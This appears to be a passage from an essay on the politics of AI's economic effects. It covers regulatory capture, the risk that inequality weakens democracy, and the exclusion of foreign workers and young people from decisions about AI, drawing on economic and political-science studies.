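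Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Large companies can do this by supporting regulation that burdens smaller rivals more. A safety test that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent of the revenue of a rival that earns $100 million. In a Verasight survey, 43 percent of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation mainly served the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public.

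There is evidence that well-meant rules can help the largest firms. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, studied the EU's 2018 privacy law. A week after it took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and the market for those services had become 17 percent more concentrated. Websites had mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google. Legislators can partly avoid this effect by exempting small firms or charging a percentage of revenue, as the main AI tax and ownership bills do.

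Olson's argument also explains why data centres lost so many local votes. The people who live near them are a small group with a lot at stake, and they know they are affected. Graduates who could not find work are scattered across the country, and most cannot tell whether AI is the reason. Politicians who respond to organised groups will therefore hear much more about data centres than about graduates who cannot get a first job.

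But the objection applies to existing policy too. Companies lobby to keep tax breaks and block new rules, so a legislature that does nothing may also be serving incumbents. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's huge capital requirements increase the technology sector's interest in capture. The companies can afford to pursue it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest more in an hour than the $79 million that super PACs spent on the whole election. The campaign money bought little in 2026, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in October, but election results cannot show how many bills politicians held back for fear of becoming the next target.

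### Could inequality make later correction harder?

Intervention may risk capture, but waiting also carries a political risk. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) describes a loop in which AI raises inequality, which gives the rich more influence and makes the public more discontented. This weakens democracy, which then does less to reduce inequality. Mass displacement could speed up this loop. Bell and Korinek recommend steering AI, strengthening workers' bargaining power, and political reforms such as public campaign funding and limits on moving between government and industry jobs.

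The evidence is stronger for some parts of the loop than for others. Earlier automation widened American pay gaps, but AI's effect on overall inequality is still mostly a forecast. The best-known study of political influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), in which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, average citizens' views had almost no separate effect on policy. But *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the same questions, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time.

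Economic shocks change how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2021 that western Europeans whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right. Voting for a radical party is still a democratic choice, so this finding is stronger evidence of discontent than of democratic decline. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (2025), by Eli Rau and Susan Stokes, provides more direct evidence of decline. It finds that elected leaders are more likely to undermine democratic institutions in unequal countries, even rich ones, though a comparison between countries cannot fully separate the effects of inequality from the effects of its causes.

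The last part of the loop is the least certain. Acemoglu, Restrepo and two colleagues found in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015) that countries collect more tax after becoming democratic, but found no consistent fall in inequality. Losing democracy might therefore reduce redistribution by less than Bell and Korinek fear.

Near-full automation would add a danger that researchers cannot measure with past data. Dorrell warns in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that if governments funded basic incomes mainly by taxing a few AI companies, they might start listening to those companies more than to voters. The 2026 elections suggest that American voters can still defeat well-funded candidates, which is a reason to adopt political safeguards now, while people have both votes and economic power.

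### People who have no vote

Even a fair national vote leaves out many of the people it affects. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would let American callers ask for a human agent in the United States instead of an AI system or a worker abroad. That would protect an agent in Ohio at the expense of one in Manila, who has no say in the decision. Likewise, Sanders's fund would pay dividends only to people in America, although he justifies it partly by pointing to the books, art and conversations that people all over the world produced.

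Future workers also have little say in decisions about AI. A 15-year-old cannot vote but will live with today's decisions for longer than almost anyone who can. Even young adults have limited influence, because Americans over 65 vote in midterms at more than twice the rate of those under 25. Young people may also want different things from older voters. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, most groups' first choice for sharing AI's gains was a cash payment, but the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership, retraining and investment in safety. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner who speaks for future generations. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations but may reject them.
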